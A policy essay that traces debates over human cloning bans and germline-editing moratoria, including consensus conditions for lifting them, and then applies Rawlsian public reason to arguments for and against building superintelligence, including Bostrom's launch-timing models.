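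In 2001 Brian Kerns, a Republican, proposed a compromise bill that would have banned cloning with the intention of starting a pregnancy, without requiring anyone to destroy the embryos that existed. It did not become law. In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration had told research institutions that anyone who wanted to clone a human being needed its permission, which it would refuse because of unresolved questions about safety. That is still the nearest thing to a national ban in the United States. The agency never followed it up, and it depends on safety, the only reason for a ban that could stop applying as the technique improves.

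### The President's Council divides

President George W. Bush wanted a permanent ban on both reproductive and research cloning, and appointed the eighteen-member President's Council on Bioethics to advise him. All seventeen members who took a position in its 2002 report, *Human Cloning and Human Dignity*, opposed reproductive cloning. According to Baptist Press, they called it "not only unsafe but morally unacceptable," so they would have objected even if it were safe. Seven of them would have permitted research cloning with regulation, seven would have banned it, and three favored a moratorium.

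The final recommendation was a permanent ban on reproductive cloning and a four-year moratorium on research cloning. Of the ten members who supported it, three preferred a moratorium on research cloning and seven would have preferred a ban. The report describes the moratorium as a partial step in what those who wanted a ban "deem to be the right direction." The moratorium would lapse if Congress took no further action. The seven members who did not support the recommendation wanted research to begin promptly under a licensing system, with a fourteen-day limit on the growth of a cloned embryo.

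The two sides disagreed about whether anyone would learn anything by waiting. The majority expected four years of animal experiments to show whether cloned embryos had any medical value that other stem cells lacked. The minority replied that animal experiments could not explain human disease well enough, so only research on cloned human embryos could reduce the uncertainty. Any moratorium meant to allow time for gathering evidence has this problem when the activity it stops is the best source of that evidence.

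The Council noted with each recommendation that its supporters back it "for different reasons" and do not all accept every argument. According to PBS NewsHour's *President's Council Rejects Complete Cloning Ban* (2002), the members thought it better to state their differences publicly than to force a "spurious consensus." Vallier would call this convergence, since each member had a reason to accept the policy without having to share anyone else's.

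Members on both sides also rejected a moratorium on cloning children, because the country might then lose its best chance of a permanent ban before somebody cloned a child. This suggests less confidence than the unanimous vote does, since people who expected the public to keep opposing cloning after a healthy clone was born would not have been in such a hurry to ban it. The Council's executive director wondered how deep the public's agreement went, and wrote in the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity's *To Clone or Not to Clone* that its first test would presumably be the birth of the first clone.

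Congress adopted neither recommendation. The Senate already had two rival bills, and Progress Educational Trust's *US panel recommends therapeutic cloning moratorium* reported that both had stalled. The Council had warned that failing to ban cloning to produce children after such a long debate would amount to tacit permission.

### From a treaty to a declaration

The same thing happened at the United Nations. France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, and the General Assembly set up a committee to consider it that December. Hardly any government wanted to defend reproductive cloning, so a treaty against that alone looked achievable. Costa Rica then proposed a treaty against all human cloning. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* records that 45 countries, including the United States, Italy and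 Spain, sponsored a resolution for the broader treaty in 2003. Another fourteen, including Belgium, Britain, China and Japan, sponsored a rival text that would have banned reproductive cloning and let each state decide whether to ban, suspend or regulate cloning for research.

Neither text came to a vote. In November 2003 Iran, acting for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the debate for two years, and the motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. Britain, China and Belgium voted to postpone, probably because they expected to lose a vote on the texts. The United States and Costa Rica voted against. The Assembly later cut the delay to one year, but by the end of 2004 governments had given up on a treaty and agreed to negotiate a non-binding declaration instead.

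On March 8, 2005, the Assembly adopted the declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, so fewer than half of its 191 members voted for it. The text calls on states to ban human cloning in all its forms "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. "Inasmuch as" can mean "because," in which case the declaration asks governments to ban research cloning too, or "to the extent that," which lets each government decide which forms are incompatible. Britain's ambassador called the text "an ambiguous declaration," according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*. Many Islamic states reportedly abstained because they saw no consensus on whether research cloning was legitimate medicine or the destruction of human life.

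Some countries changed their positions. Spain sponsored the call for a total ban in 2003, elected a Socialist government in 2004, and voted against the declaration in 2005. According to Times Higher Education's *UN resolution against human cloning lacks political weight, say opponents* (2005), every Islamic country abstained when the declaration was in committee that February, yet Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Morocco voted for it less than three weeks later. No country had changed its position on cloning children, but there was never a separate vote on that question.

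The campaign for a total ban damaged the effort to ban reproductive cloning. A treaty limited to reproductive cloning would have bound other countries to the part on which they agreed, and the United States and Costa Rica could have kept arguing against research cloning. Supporters of a total ban again preferred no law to a partial one. They could answer that a narrow treaty would have implied that research cloning was acceptable and used up their best opportunity to ban both.

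### What draws legislators to a ban

Kerry Lynn Macintosh, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has long argued that banning reproductive cloning is a mistake. Her earlier book contends that a ban violates the US Constitution and that fear of cloning is irrational. BioEdge's *Cloning ban unconstitutional, says California academic* quotes a comment on the book by the bioethicist Arthur Caplan, who asked how, in that case, cloning had become one of the most widely outlawed activities in the world. He blamed abortion politics, and saw cloning bans as a backdoor way to win legal rights for embryos.

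Caplan's explanation fits several American states but not Britain. In 2001 Britain became the first country to explicitly permit research cloning and made reproductive cloning a crime. Legislators trying to protect embryos would probably not have permitted research cloning. In the United States, abortion politics prevented a federal ban, which is the opposite of the effect Caplan described.

In 2024 Macintosh compared cloning with heritable genome editing to find out which features of a reproductive technology lead legislators to ban it. She found three that counted against cloning. It is asexual, so a child would have one genetic source instead of two. People wrongly thought of it as copying a person. And it became linked to research that destroyed embryos. Editing avoided the first two problems because it still involves an egg and a sperm, and largely avoided the third because scientists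 had by then learned to make versatile stem cells from adult tissue instead of embryos.

Macintosh predicts fierce opposition to any technique that people strongly associate with destroying embryos. One is pronuclear transfer, in which doctors combine parts of two fertilized eggs to spare a child an inherited disease of the mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. Another is in vitro gametogenesis, a future method that couples might use to make hundreds of embryos from their own cells and discard nearly all of them. The prediction may hold for the United States, but Britain legalized pronuclear transfer in 2015, and doctors in Newcastle reported eight births from it in 2025.

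Her comparison is more convincing about why legislators wanted to ban cloning than about whether they succeeded. Many anti-abortion members of Congress joined the debate because of embryo destruction, but their bills failed over the same issue. The association with copying didn't have this drawback, since it made cloning repellent to people who had never thought about embryos, and nobody had a competing interest in defending copying people.

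### How far the ban extends and what has tested it

No worldwide agreement bans human cloning, although people who want to restrain AI sometimes cite it as a technology that the world agreed to give up. A 1998 Council of Europe protocol binds only the countries that ratify it, and neither Britain nor Germany has. Many countries have passed their own laws, however. More than thirty had banned all forms of human cloning by 2005, according to The New Atlantis, and others, such as Britain, had banned only reproductive cloning. The United States remains the largest gap. When the journal surveyed the states in the 2010s, seven banned all human cloning, ten banned only its reproductive use, and more than half had no law on it. Oregon was among those without a law, although scientists there had made the first stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013.

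Nobody has verified the birth of a human clone in any country, including those with no law against cloning. Clonaid, a company founded by a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, announced one in December 2002 but never produced evidence. Since cloning laws vary so much between countries, they are unlikely to be the main reason no birth has been verified.

Difficulty is a better one. For twenty years after Dolly, scientists could not clone a monkey from a body cell, and some suspected that primates were a special case. *Embryo-Engineered Nonhuman Primate Models* describes how a Chinese team produced two healthy long-tailed macaques in 2018 and cloned five more from a gene-edited animal in 2019. After that, no one could count on biology to make a ban unnecessary, but cloning was still unsafe. *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*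 gives the live birth rates in those two experiments as 2.5% and 1.5%. It also reports a cloned rhesus monkey that survived to adulthood after researchers gave the embryo placenta-forming cells from an ordinary embryo.

At a rate of 2.5%, a clinic would have to transfer an average of forty embryos for each live birth, compared with about three for IVF patients under 35. Cloning other mammals has not become much easier with practice either. Samiec (2024), in *Molecular Mechanisms of Somatic Cell Cloning and Other Assisted Reproductive Technologies*, counts 25 cloned species and puts the success rate at between 0.1% and 5% of the eggs used. The safety argument therefore still holds, although scientists now know, as nobody did in 1997, that a few cloned primates can be healthy after many failures. The argument would no longer hold if the placenta technique or something like it raised the success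 rate to that of IVF.

The other explanation is that hardly anyone wants a cloned child. Most infertile couples can use IVF or donated eggs and sperm, which are safer and let both partners take part or choose a donor. In *The Reproductive Technology Advances No One Asked For*, published in The Scientist, a physician and a bioethicist argue that a new reproductive technique is worth developing only if it offers a specific benefit for health or infertility, and cloning offers very few people a benefit they can't get elsewhere. Where customers want clones, companies supply them. Dog owners pay tens of thousands of dollars for a copy of a pet, and polo players ride cloned ponies, though producing these clones also involves many failed embryos.

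Recent interest in human cloning is mostly about replacement body parts. When the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson announced in July 2026 that he had cloned himself "as a newborn," he had only had some of his adult cells turned back into stem cells (Landymore 2026, *Bryan Johnson Says He's Cloned Himself "As a Newborn"*). The startup R3 Bio says it wants to grow brainless monkey "organ sacks." MIT Technology Review reported that the startup's founders privately wanted to make brainless human clones, according to Futurism's *Meat Space*.

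Brainless human clones would divide the opponents of cloning and, unlike cloned children, would attract buyers. People who object only because a damaged child would suffer, or who fear for the clone's freedom, would lose those reasons to object, since there would be no one to suffer or be unfree. Finnis would think making such a clone worse than ordinary cloning, because the makers would have manufactured a human being and disabled it in order to use it.

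### Consensus, convergence or indifference

An overlapping consensus supports the principle that nobody should try to have a child by a method that will probably kill or maim the child. Catholics, Kantians and utilitarians each accept it on their own moral grounds, and none would abandon it if their side grew stronger. But this principle supports only a moratorium, because it stops applying to cloning once cloning is safe.

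Support for a permanent ban is at most convergence, in which people support the same law for different reasons. A utilitarian would lose her reason once a clinic could clone safely, and she could then object that the law no longer had a justification she could accept. Finnis would still have his reason, as would people who think nobody should choose another person's whole genome. Together they might well be a majority, but they would have to win a vote instead of relying on general agreement.

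The difference in reasons has not mattered so far because there is little demand for reproductive cloning. No patient group lobbies for it, no industry depends on it, and politicians can oppose it while disappointing almost no one. Even the failures in Congress and at the United Nations did no visible harm. The agreement ended at once over research cloning, which scientists and patients did want.

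IVF gives some idea of what might happen if cloning were safe and people wanted to use it. In the 1970s many people called IVF unnatural, and theologians and some scientists warned that it would produce damaged children. Public opposition weakened quickly after the first IVF baby turned out to be healthy, and most of the remaining objections came from people who, like Finnis, had never based their case on the danger. The comparison is limited, though, because thousands of infertile couples were waiting for IVF.

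## Germline editing: a moratorium that waits for consensus

Germline editing means changing the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, so that the child carries the change and can pass it on. Unlike cloning, it might one day give some couples the healthy, genetically related child they badly want. Scientific bodies have therefore mostly asked for a delay rather than a permanent ban. Many have wanted the delay to last until society agrees that editing should go ahead.

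Doctors already edit genes in somatic cells, which play no part in reproduction, so patients do not pass the changes on. The usual tool is CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen point and relies on the cell to repair the cut, ideally by copying a corrected template. To edit an embryo, a clinic would inject CRISPR into an egg along with the sperm. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains why this is still dangerous. CRISPR sometimes cuts in the wrong place, and occasionally a whole chromosome goes missing. It may also change only some of an embryo's cells, which biologists call mosaicism. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it can't tell whether the edit went wrong in the rest.

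Most couples at risk of passing on a disease don't need germline editing. If only some of their embryos would inherit the disease, they can use IVF and choose one without it. Editing would mainly help couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease, for example because both partners have the same recessive disease. According to Undark, a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders estimated that fewer than a dozen babies a year are born to such couples in the United States. India might have up to 200 couples certain to pass on the blood disorder beta thalassemia, and sub-Saharan Africa might have thousands certain to pass on sickle cell mutations.

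### Dates and conditions

Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 prohibits altering the DNA of human germline cells, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. The prohibition has no expiry date. A moratorium is supposed to end, so Kaan, Xafis and colleagues argue in *Germline genome editing* that proposing an open-ended one is incoherent.

Whether a moratorium ends on a date or on a condition largely determines who has to act. When a five-year moratorium runs out, the people who want to keep it must persuade the legislature to renew it. A conditional moratorium stays in force until the people who want to lift it show that the condition has been met. Some conditions are much easier to check than others. Scientists can find out whether edited monkeys stay healthy for three generations, but no experiment can establish whether a society agrees. A consensus condition allows legislators to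 lift a ban only once a stated kind of agreement exists. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* contains a similar condition.

In 2015 the US Congress added a paragraph to the federal budget that forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to acknowledge any application for a trial involving embryos with heritable modifications. Since such a trial requires the agency's permission, none can lawfully begin. The paragraph lapses with each budget, but Congress keeps renewing it, so the ban is in effect indefinite. The New Atlantis editorial *Take No for an Answer on Genetic Engineering* approves of the result but calls the law "a bit of a kludge."

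### How consensus became a condition

In January 2015 a group of American biologists and ethicists met in Napa, California, after hearing rumors that Chinese researchers had edited human embryos. In April they published a call for scientists to hold off on clinical use of germline editing. The rumors proved true the same month, though the embryos could not have developed into children. That December the American, British and Chinese science academies held an international summit in Washington. Its organizers declared that clinical use would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application."

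The requirement of consensus soon weakened. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that caution did not have to mean prohibition, and listed criteria under which regulators might allow trials. Doctors could edit only to prevent a serious disease, only if there was no reasonable alternative, and only by converting a gene to a version already common in healthy people. They would have to follow the families over generations. The committee also wanted continuing public participation, but that is a much weaker requirement than consensus, because officials can listen to objections and still go ahead.

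At the second summit, in Hong Kong in November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui told a shocked audience that he had edited embryos and transferred them to women. Twin girls had already been born, and a third child was born later. He Jiankui had recruited couples in which the man had HIV, and he tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a receptor that the virus uses to enter immune cells. Some people naturally carry a CCR5 variant that gives them some protection. But Macintosh (2022) points out in *Heritable genome editing and cognitive biases* that the experiment did not reproduce that variant but created new mutations with unknown effects. The medical justification was also poor, since fertility clinics already had safe ways to help men with HIV father uninfected children.

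A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. According to USC's *Build-A-Baby*, he had forged ethics documents. In January 2026 he told The New York Times that the three children were healthy, but Zimmer (2026) notes that nobody has independently evaluated them.

The summit's organizers condemned the experiment, but in the same statement they wrote that it was time to define a "translational pathway" toward trials. This alarmed people who thought the summit should have reacted by slowing down. In March 2019 the geneticist Eric Lander and 17 other scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a moratorium on clinical use of germline editing that would not apply to laboratory research or somatic treatments.

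Lander's group proposed that nations first allow no clinical use at all for a fixed period, such as five years. After that, a nation could permit a particular use if it took several steps:

1. It would give public notice of its intention and discuss the arguments with other countries.
2. It would evaluate the technical, medical, social and moral issues and conclude that the use was justified.
3. It would establish that its society broadly agreed both that germline editing should go ahead at all and that this particular use should.

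National authorities would decide whether consensus existed. A simple majority would not be enough, but the group did not say what would be.

In 2020 the academies and the Royal Society instead set out a pathway to heritable editing for couples with serious single-gene diseases who produced no healthy embryos, or so few that IVF with genetic testing had already failed. National regulators would approve each use, supported by international discussions. In 2021 the World Health Organization published a framework for governing the technology but didn't take a side on the moratorium. The organizers of a third summit, in London in 2023, said that heritable editing did not yet meet the conditions for use and that public debate had not concluded.

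China wrote the consensus condition into official guidance. It made implanting an edited embryo a crime in 2021, and in July 2024 its science ministry issued a guideline barring all clinical research on germline editing. *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as 'irresponsible'* (Wei, 2024) quotes the conditions under which officials could reconsider, which include that safety questions are resolved and that there is "broad social consensus." The wording closely follows the 2015 summit's.

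In May 2025 three gene and cell therapy organizations called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on germline editing. Two are professional societies, and the third is a trade association whose members include companies that sell or develop somatic treatments. The announcement, Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), followed a conference with scientists, patients, religious leaders and executives. The organizations wanted universities and funders to deny support to anyone who broke the moratorium, and suppliers to restrict access to equipment. They had a commercial as well as a moral reason for caution, since another scandal could damage public trust in their treatments. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* reported that the call has no legal force.

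The moratorium's ten-year length came from a judgment about safety. Bruce Levine, a former president of one of the societies, said scientists lacked the tools to make germline editing safe "now and for at least the next 10 years." But ISCT (2025) also cited "the absence of global ethical consensus" as a reason, and nobody proposed a way to produce that consensus by 2035. The Canadian bioethicist Kerry Bowman said in Gizmodo's *When Will Genetically Modifying Our Children Go Mainstream?* that ten concentrated years of public engagement would be useful, but he did not expect that to happen. He still preferred to have no germline editing until there was a larger consensus, which could take more than ten years.

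By November 2025 the moratorium, which began with an end date, had in effect become conditional. After news reports about companies planning to edit embryos, the three organizations repeated their call, and ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) added that editing must remain off-limits until there are robust governance, a compelling medical case and proof of safety over several generations. It also calls for years of data from successive generations of monkeys. Macaques take about four years to mature, so that work alone could take up the decade.

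### New companies and old laws

Two of the companies that prompted this statement have since closed. Cathy Tie, a biotech entrepreneur, announced the first in August 2025 under the name Manhattan Project, telling NPR (2025) that she wanted to work "in the light, with transparency." It became Manhattan Genomics and closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. Bootstrap Bio, in California, shut down in late 2025. Tie has since founded Origin Genomics, which was testing its technology on cells in New York in September 2026 (Stein, 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*).

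Preventive, the best-funded of these companies, announced in October 2025 that it had raised $30 million. Its backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Katherine Long, a reporter who investigated Preventive, told KQED that it was looking at other jurisdictions for its research, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where she said embryo editing is legal. The company denies that it is working toward a gene-edited baby and says it does only preclinical research, according to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*.

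The technology has improved too. In June 2026 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University reported editing human embryos with base editing, which rewrites single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. According to Scientific American, the researchers wrote that clinical use "remains premature." The Hastings Center's *Off Target* complains that some press coverage risked making embryo editing look safer and more inevitable than the evidence supports. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, the stem cell biologist Knoepfler (2026) responded to the research by again calling for a temporary moratorium.

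Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo was still illegal in the United States in late 2026. About seventy countries had restricted or banned it by 2020, as The New Atlantis notes, but no worldwide treaty restricts it. Private controls fill some of the gap. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses important CRISPR patents, forbids its licensees to use them on the human germline. In October 2026 Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson argued in the medical journal JAMA for standards backed by credible international oversight, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). Without such oversight, a company can look for a country with looser laws, and a child born there can later live and have children anywhere.

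### Whose agreement, and who measures it

The various calls and laws differ in what would end the ban and who would decide that it had ended.

| Call or law | What would end the ban | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Summit organizers, 2015 | Safety, and broad societal consensus on the proposed use | Not specified |
| Lander's group, 2019 | A fixed period, then consensus on editing in general and on the particular use | Each nation's authorities |
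| China's guideline, 2024 | Safety, broad social consensus and rigorous evaluation | Not specified, but in practice the government |
| Three organizations, May 2025 | Ten years | Not specified |
| The same organizations, November 2025 | Governance, medical need and safety over several generations | Not specified |
| US budget paragraph | A budget that omits it | Congress |

The organizers of the 2015 summit did not say which society had to agree. If they meant the whole world, a few governments could block agreement indefinitely. Lander's group made the condition more workable by letting each nation decide for itself after consulting others. But the group demanded so much agreement because germline editing affects the entire species, and a national decision gives other countries a hearing but no veto. This matters more for an invented enhancement, which might add something new to the species,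 than for correcting a disease mutation to a sequence that billions of people already carry.

No one explained how to measure consensus either. Polls are the obvious way, but their results depend heavily on the question asked. Macintosh cites a survey published in 2020 in which 66% of Americans approved of changing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease it would otherwise be born with. In the same survey, 66% called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology, so at least 32% gave both answers. In another poll, from December 2018, 71% favored editing embryos to prevent an incurable or fatal inherited disease, but 69% opposed it for intelligence or athletic ability. Agreement about disease is of limited use, however, because few couples need editing to prevent disease in their children. Undark reports that one biotech founder told a meeting in Berkeley in 2025 that germline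 modification "is Only for Enhancement."

It is also difficult to decide who should judge whether there is consensus. A government has reason to declare consensus early if it wants its scientists to lead the field, or never to declare it if it fears controversy. Where the government restricts public debate, as in China, an official finding of consensus might be poor evidence of what people think.

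Some critics of the 2015 meetings thought scientists had taken too much control before any public discussion began. *Limits of Responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2015) noted that the Napa group called themselves "interested stakeholders." The group's recommendations included forums of experts and a globally representative group to propose policies. *Human Genetic Engineering Demands more than a Moratorium* (Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha, 2015) objected that a pause is not enough. It argued that without continuing public deliberation, scientists would decide which risks count and the public could only react. People who think parents should not design their children at all would then have to join a discussion about how accurate the editing is.

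Hurlbut and Jasanoff later helped set up a Global Observatory for Genome Editing to bring in perspectives from religion, philosophy, law and different cultures. According to Spiked Media's *Global Observatory for Genome Editing 2025* (2025), the Observatory called for a Charter on Emerging Technologies and Human Dignity at its May 2025 summit. These efforts might improve the debate, but they would not show when it had reached agreement. Opponents of cloning united around "human dignity" mainly because they understood the term differently.

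Kaan and colleagues want almost the opposite. They think the phrase "broad societal consensus" misleadingly suggests that all of society can take part, when poverty and inequality exclude much of the world. They also doubt that treaties or national laws would work, because countries can refuse to sign treaties or withdraw from them, and a law written early may lock in an immature opinion. They recommend an "informed adaptive consensus" among the people directly involved, such as researchers and clinicians, who would revise it as knowledge grows. Medical journals, funders, universities and fertility clinics would enforce it by refusing to publish, fund or offer unacceptable work. International standards for clinical trials developed in a similar way, and many governments later wrote them into law.

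An adaptive consensus would be much easier to establish than a societal one, and it could change without an act of parliament. But it would have the least influence on people outside academic science. A company with $30 million from private investors doesn't need a grant or a journal article. Agreement among experts also doesn't give citizens who reject germline editing a reason to accept it. Kaan and colleagues also ask scientists who see promise in the technology to advocate for it and to focus "the lay mind and media on the positive." The same people would then be both advocates and judges, which is close to what Hurlbut and Jasanoff feared.

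### Whether a ban can prevent the consensus that would end it

Macintosh's main objection is that a moratorium makes the consensus it waits for very hard to reach. Psychologists have found that people tend to think something is good because it exists, and better the longer it has existed. This status quo bias favors both sexual reproduction and the unaltered human genome. People also give more weight to bad news than to good. The only edited children the public has heard of came from an unethical experiment, and counteracting that impression would take many healthy births, which a moratorium prevents.

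A ban then adds to the bias, because it becomes part of the status quo and people may take it as evidence that the technology is wrong. Macintosh points to IVF, which 85% of respondents in polls from the 1970s wanted to ban. If governments had banned it until most people approved, nobody would have met the healthy children who changed the public's mind.

She also thinks that requiring consensus on editing in general is unfair to the most sympathetic cases. Someone may support correcting the mutation that causes Tay-Sachs disease but oppose germline editing as a whole for fear of designer babies. A couple who want only the correction would then have to wait for the country to stop worrying about designer babies, even though they don't want one.

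In the United States, a formal supermajority rule would also be unconstitutional, because one Congress can't stop the next from repealing a law by an ordinary majority. Macintosh expects politicians would instead follow the polls and keep the ban until support for lifting it looked overwhelming. She proposes that Congress drop its budget paragraph and let the FDA judge applications on safety and effectiveness, as it does for other treatments. The agency would not approve trials soon, so the public would still have years to debate and could ask Congress to ban particular uses.

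Macintosh does not address a weakness in this objection. If people approve of whatever they are used to, their approval after a thousand healthy births would reflect the same bias as their disapproval now. Allowing the first births would therefore bias public opinion too, but toward approval. A ban has one advantage as a starting point, because a legislature can repeal it, whereas nobody can recall a harmful mutation once it has passed to several generations. Public opinion can also change under a ban, through successful somatic treatments, animal experiments or births in other countries.

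Still, she is right that requiring consensus first prevents people from getting the evidence most likely to produce it. The minority on President Bush's bioethics council made a similar complaint about the proposed pause in research cloning. In that case, though, the missing evidence was scientific, and animal experiments could supply some of it. For germline editing, the missing evidence is how people would feel about edited children living next door, which laboratory experiments can't show.

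### Taking "no" to mean "not yet"

The New Atlantis editors think society has already reached a consensus and that scientists refuse to accept it. Seventy countries have passed laws against heritable editing. When Democrats in the House of Representatives tried to drop the American budget provision in 2019, the appropriations committee restored it almost unanimously. Yet the summits kept calling for more discussion. The editors point out that when something is already illegal, a call for more debate usually favors relaxing the law. They quote the theologian Paul Ramsey, who accused scientists of a "frivolous conscience" when they treat moral argument as a way to justify what they will eventually do anyway.

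The summits' statements give the complaint some support. In 2015 the organizers required consensus before any clinical use, and in 2018 they called for a pathway to trials although no consensus had emerged. But the seventy laws are weaker evidence of settled opposition than the editors suggest. Most American voters have probably never heard of the budget paragraph, and Macintosh thinks it may not reflect their values at all. A legislator may also support a ban because editing is dangerous and intend to reconsider once it is safe. Judging by the polls, many citizens who oppose designer babies would permit editing for serious disease.

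A moratorium can attract people who expect it to end in opposite ways. In 2019 the Center for Genetics and Society, a California group critical of genetic engineering, endorsed the call by Lander's group because it believed that careful deliberation "will lead to a permanent ban" (*Moratorium on Germline Gains Momentum*). Lander had stressed that a moratorium was not the goal. Both could support a pause because neither had to give up anything for the first five years. After that, their disagreement would return, and the consensus condition would favor the Center, because the ban would continue as long as they disagreed.

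Suppose editing becomes as safe as IVF and 70% of a country's voters want to allow it for fatal childhood diseases. Under a rule requiring three-quarters support, the other 30% could keep the ban indefinitely, and a couple who carry the disease would have no more prospect of changing the law than opponents of abortion had under *Roe*. The conditional moratorium would have become a prohibition, and no legislature would have had to defend it as one.

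A consensus condition also departs from public reason. Rawls asked citizens to justify a law with reasons that others could accept, whereas under a consensus condition, only the number of objectors matters. Someone who opposes the edit because she thinks God forbids it, or because it disgusts her, counts as much as someone who fears for the child's health. A defender could answer that there is a public reason to require agreement, since an inherited change may affect people who never chose it. That reason is strong for an untested enhancement that could spread through a population, but much weaker when a clinic corrects a mutation to the sequence most people already have.

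## Which disputes about superintelligence public reason can handle

Some arguments about superintelligence easily meet Rawls's standard for public reasons, and some clearly fail it. Others combine a value that everyone shares with a claim that many people reject.

### Reasons that citizens could share

Survival is the easiest reason to classify as public. Many opponents of superintelligence think it might kill everyone, and nobody needs a religion or a theory of the good life to count that against it. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat that outcome as almost certain. Others think even a one-in-ten chance would be far too high.

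People also fear losing political control. Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, so a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere with her, even if they never use it. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent ruler would leave citizens unfree in Pettit's sense if they had no effective way to contest its decisions. Citizens can make this objection without accepting Pettit's whole theory, because Rawls counted an equal share in political power among the political values.

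A company or government that controlled a superintelligence might dominate everyone else, which would violate the same value. But citizens can also cite the danger of concentrated power against a ban. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could push the work into the military and make a coup more likely. He also thinks the apparatus needed to enforce a pause could move the world in a totalitarian direction.

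Both sides can also make arguments about livelihoods. Rawls required any reasonable conception of justice to ensure that all citizens have adequate means to make use of their freedoms. A translator who expects superintelligence to make her labor worthless can therefore object in public reason. A supporter can reply that it would create enough wealth to give everyone a good income. Their disagreement would then be about whether she would receive that income, which is a familiar kind of political dispute.

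### Bostrom's argument from people now alive

Better medicine is probably the strongest public reason for building superintelligence, and Bostrom has developed it in the most detail. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse aging. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die on the operating table but will not live long without surgery. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play stays safe, whereas everyone alive today is going to die anyway.

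His simplest model assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any risk below about 97%, but that threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only twenty years to people's lives, the same calculation would justify a risk of at most 33%.

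That model offers only a choice between now and never. Bostrom's next one allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let *m*₀ be the annual death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk. It follows from his formula for the best launch date that people gain by waiting only while the risk is above

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

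If we use his death rates and assume that research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, this threshold is about 19%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% today, as many experts reportedly do, should want to launch immediately, while someone who puts it at 50% should want to wait a little over nine years.

Bostrom then adds complications, such as people caring less about years in the distant future. He also assumes that safety research would go fastest once a system capable of superintelligence existed, because researchers could study the system itself. His fuller models often favor building such a system quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

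The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Bostrom admits that actual preferences may differ, for instance when an old man worries about his grandchildren. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is another exception. In *Full speed ahead*, he writes that he is 58, fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, and finds arguments for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. On Bostrom's model, his age gives him more reason to hurry than a student has, but his beliefs about the risk matter much more.

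Bostrom limits himself to what he calls mundane considerations, which most educated modern people would understand and not find outlandish. He sets aside theology, the moral status of digital minds and other "arcane" matters. This resembles public reason, but a mundane argument can still rest on a comprehensive doctrine, since such doctrines can be secular.

Part of Bostrom's argument rests on a reason any citizen can accept, which is that delay is bad because people will die of diseases that superintelligence might have cured. Citizens are much more likely to dispute that a launch is worthwhile whenever it raises the life expectancy of people now alive. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. He also acknowledges that the calculation leaves out everyone not yet born. Rawls could not have left them out, because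 he thought of society as a system of cooperation that continues from one generation to the next.

### Reasons that depend on a view of humanity's place

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching) about AI. It opens with a choice between building a new Tower of Babel and building "the city in which God and humanity dwell together" (quoted in Piro 2026, *Pope Leo’s ‘Magnifica humanitas’*). According to LaPresse (2026), Leo writes that God gave us our humanity and showed it fully in Christ, and that machines can never take its place. A reader who shares this belief might conclude that nobody should try to make something superior to human beings, but someone who does not believe in Christ has no reason to accept the premise.

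Rawls's standards permit what Leo did, because churches belong to the background culture, where public reason does not apply. A legislator who wanted to ban superintelligence on the basis of the encyclical would have to add political reasons in due course. Leo himself gives some when he writes about the dignity of work and the concentration of power. Rawls explicitly accepted Catholic ideas of solidarity and the common good as public reasons when they are expressed in terms of political values.

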